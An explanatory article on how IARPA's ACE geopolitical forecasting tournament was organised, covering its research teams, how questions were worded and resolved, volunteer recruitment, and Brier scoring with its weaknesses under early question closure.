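# How the IARPA ACE forecasting tournament was designed: questions, Brier scoring and benchmarks

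## What IARPA asked for and how the program was organised

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a research program that ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Its sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five research teams recruited volunteers, asked them a shared set of questions about world affairs, and submitted probability forecasts every day. An independent evaluator scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

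IARPA opened in 2007. It funds projects that are likely to fail but would be very valuable if they worked, and according to its *Our Mission* page, it leaves the operational use of the results to the intelligence agencies. In *HFC Proposers' Day*, a briefing for bidders on a later forecasting program, IARPA describes its method as open competition, measurable goals and independent testing (Goldstein, 2016). With ACE, it tried to apply that method to research on human judgment.

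### Forecasts in words and forecasts in numbers

The name Aggregative Contingent Estimation comes from intelligence jargon. Analysts call a forecast (will this government fall within a year?) an "estimate", and one that depends on an earlier event or action (will it fall if the United States imposes sanctions?) a "contingent estimate". "Aggregative" refers to combining many people's judgments, which the agencies did not usually do. In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, the program manager's first briefing for bidders, Matheny (2010) described intelligence forecasts as typically qualitative and made by single analysts or small groups, who generally did not quantify their disagreement.

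Nobody can score a forecast that says only that something "might happen". *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction fails can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it still will. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team in ACE, so they are not neutral about tournaments, but this point is hard to dispute.

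A probability forecast rules out those replies. IARPA's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2010) gives its form as "there is a probability P of event E in time period T". A single forecast of 70 percent cannot be proved right or wrong, but across a hundred forecasts, anyone can check whether the events rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time. Conditional forecasts are harder to check because each can be tested only if its condition is met. If the sanctions are never imposed, nobody learns whether the forecast of their effect was any good.

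The simplest way to combine probabilities is to average them. If four people give an event 40, 60, 70 and 90 percent, the unweighted average is 65 percent, and some of their errors cancel. (The official documents call this an "unweighted linear opinion pool".) A prediction market combines probabilities through trading. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, give the example of an option that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. Traders who think the price is too low buy the option, which pushes the price up, and a price of $0.60 implies a chance of roughly 60 percent. In a prediction poll, by contrast, people type in their probabilities and an algorithm combines them.

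Simple averages and prediction markets are both crude ways to combine forecasts, but by 2010 researchers had found it hard to improve on either. IARPA made this the premise of its formal call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). One of the studies it cited, by Chen and colleagues, used 2003 data from an online contest called ProbabilitySports. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani and colleagues, 2006) summarises the result: a simple average was about as accurate as prediction market prices. Enthusiasts for markets rate them higher. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), a paper from one of the ACE teams, says that markets typically beat the unweighted average, but acknowledges that weighted forecasts, the best option in theory, have had surprising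 trouble beating it.

IARPA bet that earlier weighting schemes had lacked data. A few had shown promise by giving more weight to people with a good record, a certain cognitive style or a sound idea of what other forecasters knew, but no one had yet tuned such weights on detailed records of many forecasters.

### The solicitation

IARPA published a request for information on February 1, 2010, with replies due on March 1. It offered no money, but asked for existing methods that outdid the unweighted average of experts and took each expert only a few minutes per question. On May 19, Jason Matheny, the program manager, presented a draft plan at a "Proposers' Day" for potential bidders. Groups also used the day to look for partners. MIT, for example, advertised a technique by the economist Drazen Prelec and said it was open to joining other people's projects. IARPA released the solicitation on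 June 30 and set the deadline for August 18.

In May, Matheny described a five-year program in which teams would spend the first year on forecasting questions they chose themselves. By June, the plan had changed to a four-year program in which IARPA would assign every team the same questions starting in the third month. This gave the teams less time to practice but let IARPA compare them directly before deciding which to keep.

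Each bidder had to take on three tasks. The first was eliciting forecasts. Volunteers had to be able to forecast whether an event would happen, when, or how large it would be, give a line or two of reasons, and revise their entries as news came in. The software had to support more than 1,000 people in different places and include all their training. The second and central task was combining the forecasts. Teams had to turn many judgments into a single forecast substantially more accurate than both the unweighted average and a conventional market. To help with this, IARPA let them collect background data on each forecaster, using no more than 30 minutes of that person's time. It otherwise left the methods almost entirely to the teams.

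The third task was to communicate forecasts so that officials would not misread them. IARPA planned to test whether representative users could interpret each team's displays and carry out tasks with them. The pass mark was an average score of 85 percent at the end of the second year and 95 percent at the end of the third. These tests did not measure whether officials wanted probability estimates. When Samotin and colleagues later interviewed 25 national security professionals about why crowd forecasts had made so little headway in intelligence reporting, 56 percent cited a lack of interest in such estimates. None knew of any attempt to put ACE-style poll results into a finished report.

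IARPA also barred teams from entering an unweighted average or a conventional prediction market, which makes sense, since those were the methods to beat. The word "conventional" left room for unusual markets, and one team based its whole entry on such a market.

The second exclusion covered schemes that encourage "strategic misreporting". In a contest with one prize, for instance, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely may do better to report 95 percent, because only an extreme forecast can win outright. IARPA wanted to be able to ask analysts with outlying opinions for their reasons, which would be pointless if those weren't their real opinions.

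Finally, teams could not pay forecasters for accuracy. They could reimburse people for their time at a minimal flat rate, and reward good forecasting only with tokens such as certificates, medals or pins. IARPA gave no reason in the solicitation, but two seem likely. The method was ultimately meant for government analysts, and the prediction market that IARPA helped launch on the agencies' classified network in 2010 used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had also set an unhappy precedent with its earlier plan for a market on events such as coups and terrorist attacks. A news story excerpted in UC Irvine's *U.S. intelligence tests crowd-sourcing against its experts* (2012) contrasts that plan with IARPA's program, in which participants could not profit from their predictions.

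### One year at a time

Each contract had a 12-month base period followed by three 12-month options, so no team was guaranteed four years of work. In month 11 of each year, IARPA would measure a team's accuracy against that year's target, a set percentage improvement over the average of a control crowd. In month 12 it would tell the team whether it had another year. IARPA reserved this decision to "the sole discretion of the Government". Performance mattered most, but program priorities and the available budget also counted, so a team could hit its target and still lose its funding. Teams that offered only "minor enhancements" could expect to be dropped.

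George Mason University (2011) put its contract at $2.2 million initially and nearly $8.2 million if IARPA funded all four years, so almost three quarters of the total depended on those renewals. Five contracts of that size would come to about $41 million, which fits the $50 million that the press reported for the whole program.

Requiring a measured gain every year helps a sponsor keep researchers focused and stop funding ideas that do not work. It also favours methods that produce accuracy quickly. IARPA planned to ask only unconditional questions in the first year, so a team with a good method for linked or conditional events would face its first renewal decision before it had much chance to demonstrate that method. IARPA also measured accuracy on a team's final forecast, where it is hard to tell a good algorithm from a good crowd.

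Tetlock and his co-authors, whose team won the tournament, warn against assuming that the winner of such a contest contributes most to science. They credit the rival programs with several discoveries, including a method David Budescu and Eva Chen developed to distinguish forecasters who add something to a group from those who free-ride on it. Budescu and Chen later tested the method on the winning team's data, working with Mellers, Tetlock and others, in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues).

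### The five teams

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Three were companies or private laboratories, though academics did much of the research on those teams too.

Applied Research Associates worked with psychologists and statisticians from seven universities to identify the experts in the crowd. Volunteers rated their own knowledge of fields such as economics or military affairs. UC Irvine's *Crowd mentality* (2011) describes how the models used those ratings, together with the volunteers' actual answers, to weight each person's opinion. Turner and Steyvers, of the Irvine group, added a correction for systematic distortions in how people state probabilities.

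Draper also looked for experts, building on Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", the method that MIT had advertised at the Proposers' Day (Draper 2011). Participants give their own answer and guess how everyone else will answer, and credit goes to answers that prove more common than the group predicted. This is useful because it can identify knowledgeable people before the outcome of any question is known.

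George Mason's team, DAGGRE, built the one unconventional market. Ordinary prediction markets treat every question as separate, but traders in DAGGRE's "combinatorial" market could also bet on how one event bears on another, so a change in the price of the first carried over to the second.

Jacobs ran its project, INFORMED, from Ann Arbor, Michigan. The full name, "INterrelated FOrecasts Reflecting Models behind Experts' Decisions", suggests that Jacobs was interested in the reasoning behind forecasts as well as the numbers. But in its recruiting notice on SciStarter, Jacobs promised little more than "novel concepts" that went beyond traditional ways of pooling opinion.

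The Good Judgment Project held the Berkeley contract. Tetlock and Mellers applied while they were at Berkeley but were leaving for the University of Pennsylvania when they heard they had won, which is why accounts of the program place the team at either university. The team tested several ideas through experiments, randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without training and alone or in groups, and kept what improved accuracy. Each year it also moved the best 2 percent of forecasters into elite groups of "superforecasters", and it put considerable effort into the algorithm that combined everyone's answers.

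### Five teams, then one

ACE began later than planned. IARPA had meant to start in the fall of 2010 and release the first questions about two months later. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers recalls waiting three or four months to hear about the application, which would have taken up most of that autumn. Funding for the Applied Research Associates team began in May 2011, and the first tournament questions went out in September 2011. The end date therefore moved from 2014 to 2015.

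The larger departure from the plan came in 2013, when four of the five teams left. Mellers says that IARPA cut off their funding after the second year. Chen and colleagues give the same date in their slides, but say that the Good Judgment Project "eliminated" the other teams. The timing suggests that IARPA used the renewal clause. If contract years ran from May to April, as Irvine's did, the second option came up in spring 2013, and IARPA could end a contract by not exercising it.

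The gap in accuracy appears to be why IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that after two years the Good Judgment Project had improved on the benchmark by more than the other four teams combined. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own figures, according to which it beat its university rivals by 30 to 70 percent. In the second year, its superforecasters also passed the accuracy goal that IARPA had set for the fourth. IARPA would have had little reason to keep paying the other teams to catch up, although this is an inference from the scores and it may have considered other factors too.

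Better methods explain only part of that gap. According to the case study, four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. Mellers says her team "recruited more people than the other teams" and had better access to those who could supply volunteers. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10 percent of their forecasters' advantage over the other programs to recruitment and retention, and a larger share to statistics. Even by the winners' own estimate, then, IARPA was partly rewarding skill at recruiting and keeping forecasters.

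George Mason described its exit differently. In May 2013, *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting*, a post from the AI research institute MIRI, quoted the team's announcement that it was moving from geopolitics to science and technology "to better use its combinatorial capabilities". Charles Twardy, the team's principal investigator, wrote in the comments on *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science and technology* that it had done substantially better than both a baseline average and a baseline market on the geopolitical questions. If so, a team could beat both of the methods that IARPA had called hard to beat and still not reach the third year. George Mason continued to work with IARPA, which lists it as a prime contractor on ForeST, a later program for forecasting science and technology.

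The Good Judgment Project carried on alone for two more years. It now tried to beat control groups, IARPA's remaining targets and the intelligence analysts trading on the classified market.

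## Writing the questions and recruiting the forecasters

To compare the teams, IARPA needed a steady supply of questions that would have clear outcomes within months, and it planned to get many of them from the teams. Each team would nominate 50 questions in the first month of the program and again in months 9, 21 and 33, with "references for verification", or sources that would show what had happened. Five teams would nominate 250 questions in each round, and the tournament would use about 100 a year. The program manager would make the final choice and could also use questions from elsewhere.

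A team might be tempted to nominate questions that suited its own forecasters. IARPA limited the effect of this by making the final choice itself and giving every team the same questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the teams forecast the same events under criteria fixed in advance.

The same questions can suit one forecasting method better than another. IARPA said in the solicitation that conditional questions would be simple enough not to need combinatorial methods, which left George Mason's combinatorial market little chance to use its specialty. This is consistent with the reason the team gave for leaving geopolitics in 2013.

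IARPA kept close to its target of 100 questions a year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) counts 85 questions that closed in the first year and 114 in the second. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) reports that forecasters received 507 questions between September 2011 and May 2014, of which 344 closed with known outcomes and counted toward accuracy. Part of the difference is that the 507 include branches of conditional questions whose conditions never came true.

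Most questions concerned politics, conflict or finance. A few were unusual, such as whether investigators would find raised levels of polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains.

### The wording of a question

A usable question needs an event, a deadline and a rule for settling it. In November 2011, IARPA asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before January 1, 2012. This wording is more precise than "fall from power", and its final phrase covers unlisted exits, such as death. The question would close as "yes" on the day Berlusconi left office, or as "no" if the deadline passed first. It opened on November 8 and closed on November 12, when he resigned.

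IARPA had already asked the same question in September with a deadline of October 1, and Berlusconi was still in office when it closed. Someone who was sure in early September that he would soon leave office would have been wrong on the first question and right on the second. The Good Judgment Project warned its forecasters about this in their training, which Moore and colleagues reproduce. If the question is whether the Saudi monarchy will survive until March 1 and it collapses on March 2, a forecaster who predicted the collapse gets no credit for being nearly right.

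Another early question shows how much the event a question literally describes can differ from the one people have in mind. On September 1, 2011, IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a "lethal confrontation" in the East or South China Sea before the end of the year. Most readers would picture warships clashing over disputed islands. In December, a Chinese fishing captain fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer who had stopped his boat in South Korean waters. The killing had nothing to do with China's territorial claims, but the question closed as "yes" because the officer belonged to a government force and had died in a confrontation.

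It surprised many of the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters, who had been lowering their probabilities as the deadline approached, which is normally sound practice. If such clashes happen in a fifth of five-month periods, a forecaster who has seen no sign of trouble might start at 20 percent and be down to about 4 percent with a few weeks left. In its training for the following year, the project told people to be wary of extreme probabilities when one impulsive person, such as a boat captain or a junior officer, could decide the outcome.

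IARPA changed the wording too. When it asked the question again in January 2012, the confrontation had to be "significant", and the question stayed open until its deadline. A version from March 2013 named Japan and China as the parties, and one from January 2014 required a clash between their national military forces, so an act by a fishing captain could not have decided the outcome. The later versions were also closer to what an official would want to know, since a 20 percent chance of any death at sea involving a coast guard is a very different warning from a 20 percent chance of a naval battle.

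Words like "significant" are useful in a forecasting question only if someone defines them. For a question about an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, the definition was at least 20 people infected and five casualties, according to Mellers, Stone and colleagues in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Without a similar definition, it is harder to see how anyone could have settled whether "a civil war" would break out in Syria between February 21 and April 1, 2012, since the government and armed rebels had already been fighting for months. The question stayed open until its last day, so IARPA had apparently not seen enough to call the fighting a civil war.

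### Types of question

Of the 199 questions that closed in the first two years, 150 had yes-or-no answers. Others offered three to five answers, and forecasters divided a probability of 100 percent among them. For Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012, the choices were Ma Ying-jeou, Tsai Ing-wen or neither. Some sets of answers had a natural order. When IARPA asked when Nouri al-Maliki would cease to be prime minister of Iraq, forecasters chose among three consecutive periods and a fourth answer, that he would still be in office on April 1, 2013.

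IARPA had also planned to ask for quantities, such as a country's growth rate or the number of cell phones in use worldwide. Such questions did appear, but forecasters seemingly chose from a few ranges, since Moore and colleagues describe every closed question as having two to five outcomes. This let IARPA treat a question about the price of oil the same way as one about an election.

Conditional questions began in the second year, as planned. A typical one had two branches, each with a yes-or-no answer. For example, one question asked whether North Korea would carry out another successful nuclear detonation before March 1, 2014, (a) if a United Nations sanctions committee first added names to its list, or (b) if it did not. Forecasters answered both branches, but only the branch whose condition was met could be tested.

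In the list that Moore and colleagues published, around 70 questions are tested branches marked "a" or "b", and about three-quarters of those are "b". If the letters always mean what they do in the North Korean example, IARPA mostly tested how well people forecast when the condition was not met. An official who wants to know what sanctions would do needs forecasts for the other branch, in which the sanctions are imposed.

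### Short horizons

IARPA asked for questions with horizons of one month to more than twelve months. Mellers and colleagues report that questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days and ranged from 2 to 418 days, though their later paper gives the average as 109. The 418-day question was whether Macedonia would join NATO. A question on whether Spanish bond yields would reach 7 percent opened on July 16, 2012 and closed two days later.

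The program needed questions that resolved quickly because IARPA had to judge each team in month 11, and a question that took three years to resolve couldn't have helped it decide which teams to keep. Forecasters also got results while they still remembered their reasoning, and the researchers could tune their algorithms on dozens of outcomes each year.

ACE hardly tested forecasts beyond about a year. The longest question in the published list, on whether India or Brazil would gain a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, covered 18 months. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecast events up to five years away and often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Good results at three months do not overturn that finding, because the two studies covered different time horizons.

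Short deadlines also favor forecasters who expect things to stay as they are. Of the eight questions that opened on January 23, 2012, only one closed early, when Yemen held its presidential election. The other seven ran to their deadlines, so the Taliban had not begun official talks, Pakistan's prime minister had kept his job and Israel had not released a jailed Palestinian politician. A forecaster who knew little about these countries but assumed that dramatic events seldom happen within ten weeks would have done well, so the skill was in identifying the exceptions.

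A question's subject also gave some forecasters an edge. Mellers and colleagues point out that on a question about whether oil would pass $115 a barrel, a numerate forecaster would check how far the price had to move and how often it moved that much in a period of the same length. Knowing about Middle Eastern politics might help less.

Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer. The Good Judgment Project required only 25 answers a year for payment, and its average participant tried 46 percent of the questions in the first year and 24 percent in the third. Picking easy questions would improve a forecaster's score, so the researchers compared each person's score on a question with the scores of others who had answered it.

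### The cost of writing questions

Recent attempts to automate question writing suggest how much work it involves. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models with web search to draft questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other models then checked each draft for ambiguity, difficulty and whether anyone could settle it. Of the 14,073 drafts, 1,499 were kept, or about one in nine.

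An expert settled 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found that three had to be voided (canceled without a score). From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96 percent of their questions were clear and verifiable, though with such a small sample, the share needing to be voided could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. One of the three had to be voided because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data, which no editor could have fixed. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has voided about 8 percent of its questions.

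Other experts reviewed 149 of the machine-written questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting. They rejected a larger share than the voiding rate would suggest, partly because a dull question can still be easy to settle.

The expert needed 13 minutes to settle each question, with some help from AI. At that speed, one person could settle all 344 scored ACE questions in about two working weeks. The automated system got the outcome wrong in roughly 5 percent of cases. If IARPA's questions were about as reliable as those on Metaculus, IARPA would have had to void about 8 percent of them, even with five teams of researchers suggesting questions.

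### Rules for recruiting forecasters

IARPA left recruitment to the teams and expected each to find hundreds or thousands of volunteers, most of whom would stay for several years. Participants had to agree not to join any other ACE study. Without this rule, someone trained by one team could have used that training on another, and the same few good forecasters might have raised the scores of several teams.

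The volunteers also had to be plausible substitutes for intelligence analysts. IARPA described a workforce of many thousands across 16 agencies, with less than a year to more than 30 years of experience and degrees from bachelor's to doctorate in subjects from linguistics to engineering. Bidders had to explain how their volunteers would match that diversity. IARPA warned that a method whose success depended on one particular crowd would probably not work well inside the agencies.

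The flat, minimal payments kept costs down and stopped teams from paying more to get better forecasters. But teams had to rely on people who enjoyed the work, and most had trouble finding and keeping enough of them.

The Applied Research Associates team is an example of that trouble. Its public website attracted plenty of people early on. *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting*, by Turner and Steyvers, used data from 817 participants and 51 questions in a single month. By January 2012, 1,233 volunteers had made forecasts on 104 events, according to *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014). But the average volunteer had answered only about ten questions, and 420 people had answered ten or more. Most never revised a forecast. The site's only explicit reward was a place on a leaderboard.

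George Mason's market had a similar imbalance. In *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that most of its value came from "a few dozen of our thousands of participants". Someone who makes only two forecasts is of almost no use to a method that weights forecasters by their past performance.

### The Good Judgment Project's volunteers

The Good Judgment Project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. It started the first year with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 gave probabilities directly and 653 traded in a prediction market. It started the second year with 1,648. Mellers and colleagues report that those who met the entry requirements were 36 years old on average, 83 percent were men, and 64 percent had some postgraduate training.

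Applicants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests, well beyond the 30 minutes that IARPA had allowed for background data. The longer tests gave the researchers far more to study and probably also discouraged people who would soon have lost interest.

Forecasters who made enough forecasts were paid $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, plus $100 if they had returned from the first. Payment did not depend on accuracy. For someone who spent an hour a week forecasting, the first year's payment came to less than $5 an hour. Even so, 7 percent of those giving probabilities dropped out in the first year and 3 percent in the second, when most had returned from the first. Moore and colleagues put dropout at 12 percent over a nine-month season, which is still low for a volunteer project.

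They were more active than the visitors to the Applied Research Associates site, answering an average of 47 questions each in the first year, but they were not much more likely to revise their answers. They made an average of about 1.4 forecasts per question, so most people answered only once.

The project then assigned its volunteers to groups at random. In the first year, some received no training, some were trained to imagine different scenarios, and some were trained in probability. Within each of those groups, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, some joined teams of up to 25, and some traded in a market. The volunteers who gave probabilities rather than trading formed nine groups, with an average of 177 people in each. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute a lasting difference in accuracy between groups to the training or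 the teamwork, rather than to keener volunteers having chosen to be trained.

In the second year, the researchers dropped the weaker methods and reassigned the people who had been using them, so the untrained group now included some who had taken the scenario course. This would tend to make the benefit of probability training look smaller than it was. The 60 superforecasters were chosen for their first-year results rather than at random, and worked in five teams of 12. Their later success therefore reflects both their ability and the effect of working with one another, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

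No one randomly assigned volunteers to the five research teams, so comparing the Good Judgment Project with George Mason meant comparing their volunteers as well as their methods. Comparisons between groups within the Good Judgment Project did not have this problem.

### Volunteers as stand-ins for analysts

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers resembled analysts in having degrees and enough interest in world affairs to spend their evenings on them. But about a quarter were not US citizens, which would have ruled them out of jobs that require a security clearance.

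The forecasters also scored unusually well on reasoning tests. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. This group averaged 8.6 out of 12 on a short test of pattern recognition, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. They did about as well as MIT students on three trick questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. Analysts may well score highly too, but without their results we can't tell how closely the forecasters resembled them.

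The working conditions differed even more. A volunteer could skip a question about Mali and answer one about the Nikkei index, while an analyst generally has to cover an assigned subject. Analysts also have secret information and reputations to protect. The government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, says that analysts may be reluctant to give numerical forecasts that others can score, and that anonymity made it easier for forecasters to take that risk.

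The program's volunteer forecasters did about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications, according to a claim quoted in a prize-winning essay from the U.S. Naval Institute. This secondhand claim suggests that access to secrets was less of an advantage than it sounds. It does not show whether analysts would improve as much if they used the same methods.

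IARPA had planned to take delivery of each remaining team's software in the fourth year and test it on a group of analysts, using questions that the program manager chose. It wanted to be able to adjust the algorithms' settings after delivery, presumably because weights tuned on volunteers might not suit the intended users.

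## Scoring the forecasts with the Brier rule

In its solicitation, IARPA planned to measure accuracy in two ways. For events with a fixed set of answers, it would use the "mean quadratic score", better known as the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For quantities such as a country's growth rate, it would square the percentage error. Both measures applied to a team's combined forecast. Teams could score their individual volunteers however they liked, but the Good Judgment Project used the Brier score for them too.

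### The formula and its two scales

To calculate a Brier score, take the probability given to each possible answer and subtract 1 if the answer turned out to be right or 0 if it was wrong. Then square the differences and add them up. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 90 percent on an event happening and therefore 10 percent on it not happening:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
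- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in a wrong answer scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5 whatever happens. Moving from 50 to 90 percent improves the score by 0.48 if the event happens and worsens it by 1.12 if it does not, so the move improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 70 percent.

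Some writers count only one of the two answers on a yes-or-no question. The 90 percent forecast then scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and the scale runs from 0 to 1. Both versions rank forecasters in the same order on such questions, but the numbers are easy to confuse. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25 on this scale but 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale, where 0.25 is quite respectable.

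Even specialists confuse the one-sided and two-sided Brier scores. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) score a 60 percent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria. They write out the two-sided sums, which come to 0.32 if he stayed and 0.72 if he fell, but report the one-sided values of 0.16 and 0.36.

### Why honesty gives the best score

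A simpler rule would award forecasters the probability they gave to the correct answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this as an example of a rule that fails. Someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely would score 0.68 points on average by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming to be certain.

With the Brier score, exaggeration does not pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports r. The expected score is:

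2[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]
= 2(r − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the term before it is smallest when r equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Such a rule suited IARPA, which had excluded schemes that encourage strategic misreporting.

The proof assumes that people want the lowest possible average score. Some may care more about their rank, which the Good Judgment Project rewarded by showing the top tenth of each group on leaderboards and promoting the top 2 percent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests of ten questions. Skilled simulated forecasters who randomly moved their least certain answer to 0 or 100 percent reached the top five more often than equally skilled ones who reported honestly. Such gambling works best when there are few questions, but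 the project's volunteers typically answered dozens a year.

### Averaging over days

IARPA scored each team's daily forecasts, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions, according to Merkle and Hartman's *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018).

Suppose a team gives an event a 60 percent chance for 50 days and 90 percent for the next 50, and the event then happens. The team scores 0.32 on each of the first 50 days and 0.02 on each of the rest, so its score for the question is the average, 0.17. A team that moved to 90 percent after only 10 days would score 0.05, and one that waited 90 days would score 0.29. All three teams end with the same forecast, but the one that reached it first gets the lowest and therefore best score, which suits a program meant to provide early warning.

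Averaging the daily scores within each question, and then across questions, gives every question equal weight. If IARPA had pooled all the daily scores, a 418-day question would have counted 209 times as much as a 2-day question. With two-step averaging, however, each day on the 2-day question counts 209 times as much as a day on the 418-day question.

IARPA required every team to forecast every open question daily, so missing forecasts were not a problem in the official scores, but individual volunteers did leave gaps. In the Good Judgment Project's data, a person's latest forecast on a given day counted for that day, as Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*. The project then averaged a person's scores only over the days when that person had an active forecast, according to Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020)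 in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*.

Someone who joined in the final week therefore missed the hardest days without penalty. In the first year, on questions open for at least a month, untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.44 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.31 for those made in the last. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefits of training and teamwork remained after accounting for when people first answered and how often they revised.

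Schuler and colleagues would give a forecaster the worst possible score, 2, for every missing day, and put more weight on errors made near the end. This would discourage people from waiting, but a missing forecast would score as badly as total certainty in a wrong answer. Someone with no idea could cut the penalty from 2 to 0.5 by entering 50 percent, so the organizers might collect many uninformative forecasts.

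Volunteers could also improve their averages by skipping questions, which IARPA's teams could not do. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster whose average is 0.18 on the 0-to-2 scale should avoid any question where the chance is between 10 and 90 percent, even if they know that chance exactly.

### When a question closes early

In the solicitation, IARPA planned to average accuracy until a forecast "expires", which could mean either the day of the event or the original deadline. Merkle and Hartman's account shows that averaging stopped at whichever came first. On a question about conflict between China and North Korea in 2014, for instance, teams would forecast until a conflict began or the year ended, and their average covered only the days the question had been open. This rule gives a forecaster who revises daily a reason to exaggerate early on.

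Imagine a 100-day question on whether a parliament will ratify a treaty. The vote is on day 20, and the treaty has a 20 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the question closes that day. If it fails, the question stays open until day 100, but there will be no second vote, so the forecaster can safely report 0 percent for the remaining 80 days.

Suppose a treaty has a 20 percent chance of passing in a vote on day 20. The question closes if the treaty passes and otherwise stays open until day 100. An honest forecaster reports 20 percent until the vote. If the treaty passes, the average covers only those 20 days, and the score is 1.28. If it fails, the forecaster reports 0 percent for the other 80 days, which each score 0, and the average is 0.016. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the expected score is about 0.27. A forecaster who instead reports 56 percent until the vote can expect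 about 0.18, which is a third lower and therefore better, despite misstating the chance by 36 points.

The best early report in a case like this is p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the true chance and f is the share of the full period that will have passed when the event comes. Here that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 56 percent. In Sempere and Lawsen's own example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of the second week of a year-long question, and the best report is 74 percent. In another, an event has a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They print 99.86 percent as the best report, but their formula gives about 88 percent, which is still far above the true chance.

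A person who enters one forecast and never changes it gains nothing from exaggerating, because every day has the same score and the average is an ordinary Brier score. Most of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers answered a question only once, so the flaw probably mattered more for the teams' algorithms, which researchers could tune to do well under the official rule.

Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this made extremizing (moving an averaged probability closer to 0 or 1) look better than it was, but guess that the effect was small. In one of their examples, with the risk spread over several days, extremizing improved the score by about 6 percent under the flawed rule but slightly worsened it under a corrected one.

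People involved in ACE knew about the problem. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during ACE, but that other participants voted not to correct it. An unpublished paper on the problem lists C. R. Twardy, evidently the leader of George Mason's team, as a co-author.

The fix is to divide by the number of days the question could have been open, even if it closes early. Each day then has a fixed weight and works like a separate question with its own proper score. But a question that closes early counts for less. The November question on Berlusconi closed within five days and could have run for nearly eight weeks, so it would have had less than a tenth of its full weight. IARPA could no longer have counted every question equally, which may be why the participants did not change the rule, though Sempere and Lawsen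 do not give the participants' reasons.

### Ranges and ordered answers

IARPA also planned to use the squared percentage error, but there seem to have been no forecasts to apply it to, because questions about quantities offered a choice of ranges, which the Brier score could also cover.

Percentage errors would have been awkward anyway, because a few stagnant economies could have decided the contest. If a country's economy grows by 10 percent and a team forecasts 11 percent, the error is 10 percent of the true figure. If the economy grows by 0.1 percent and the team forecasts 1.1 percent, the forecast is still off by one percentage point, but the error is 1,000 percent of the true figure.

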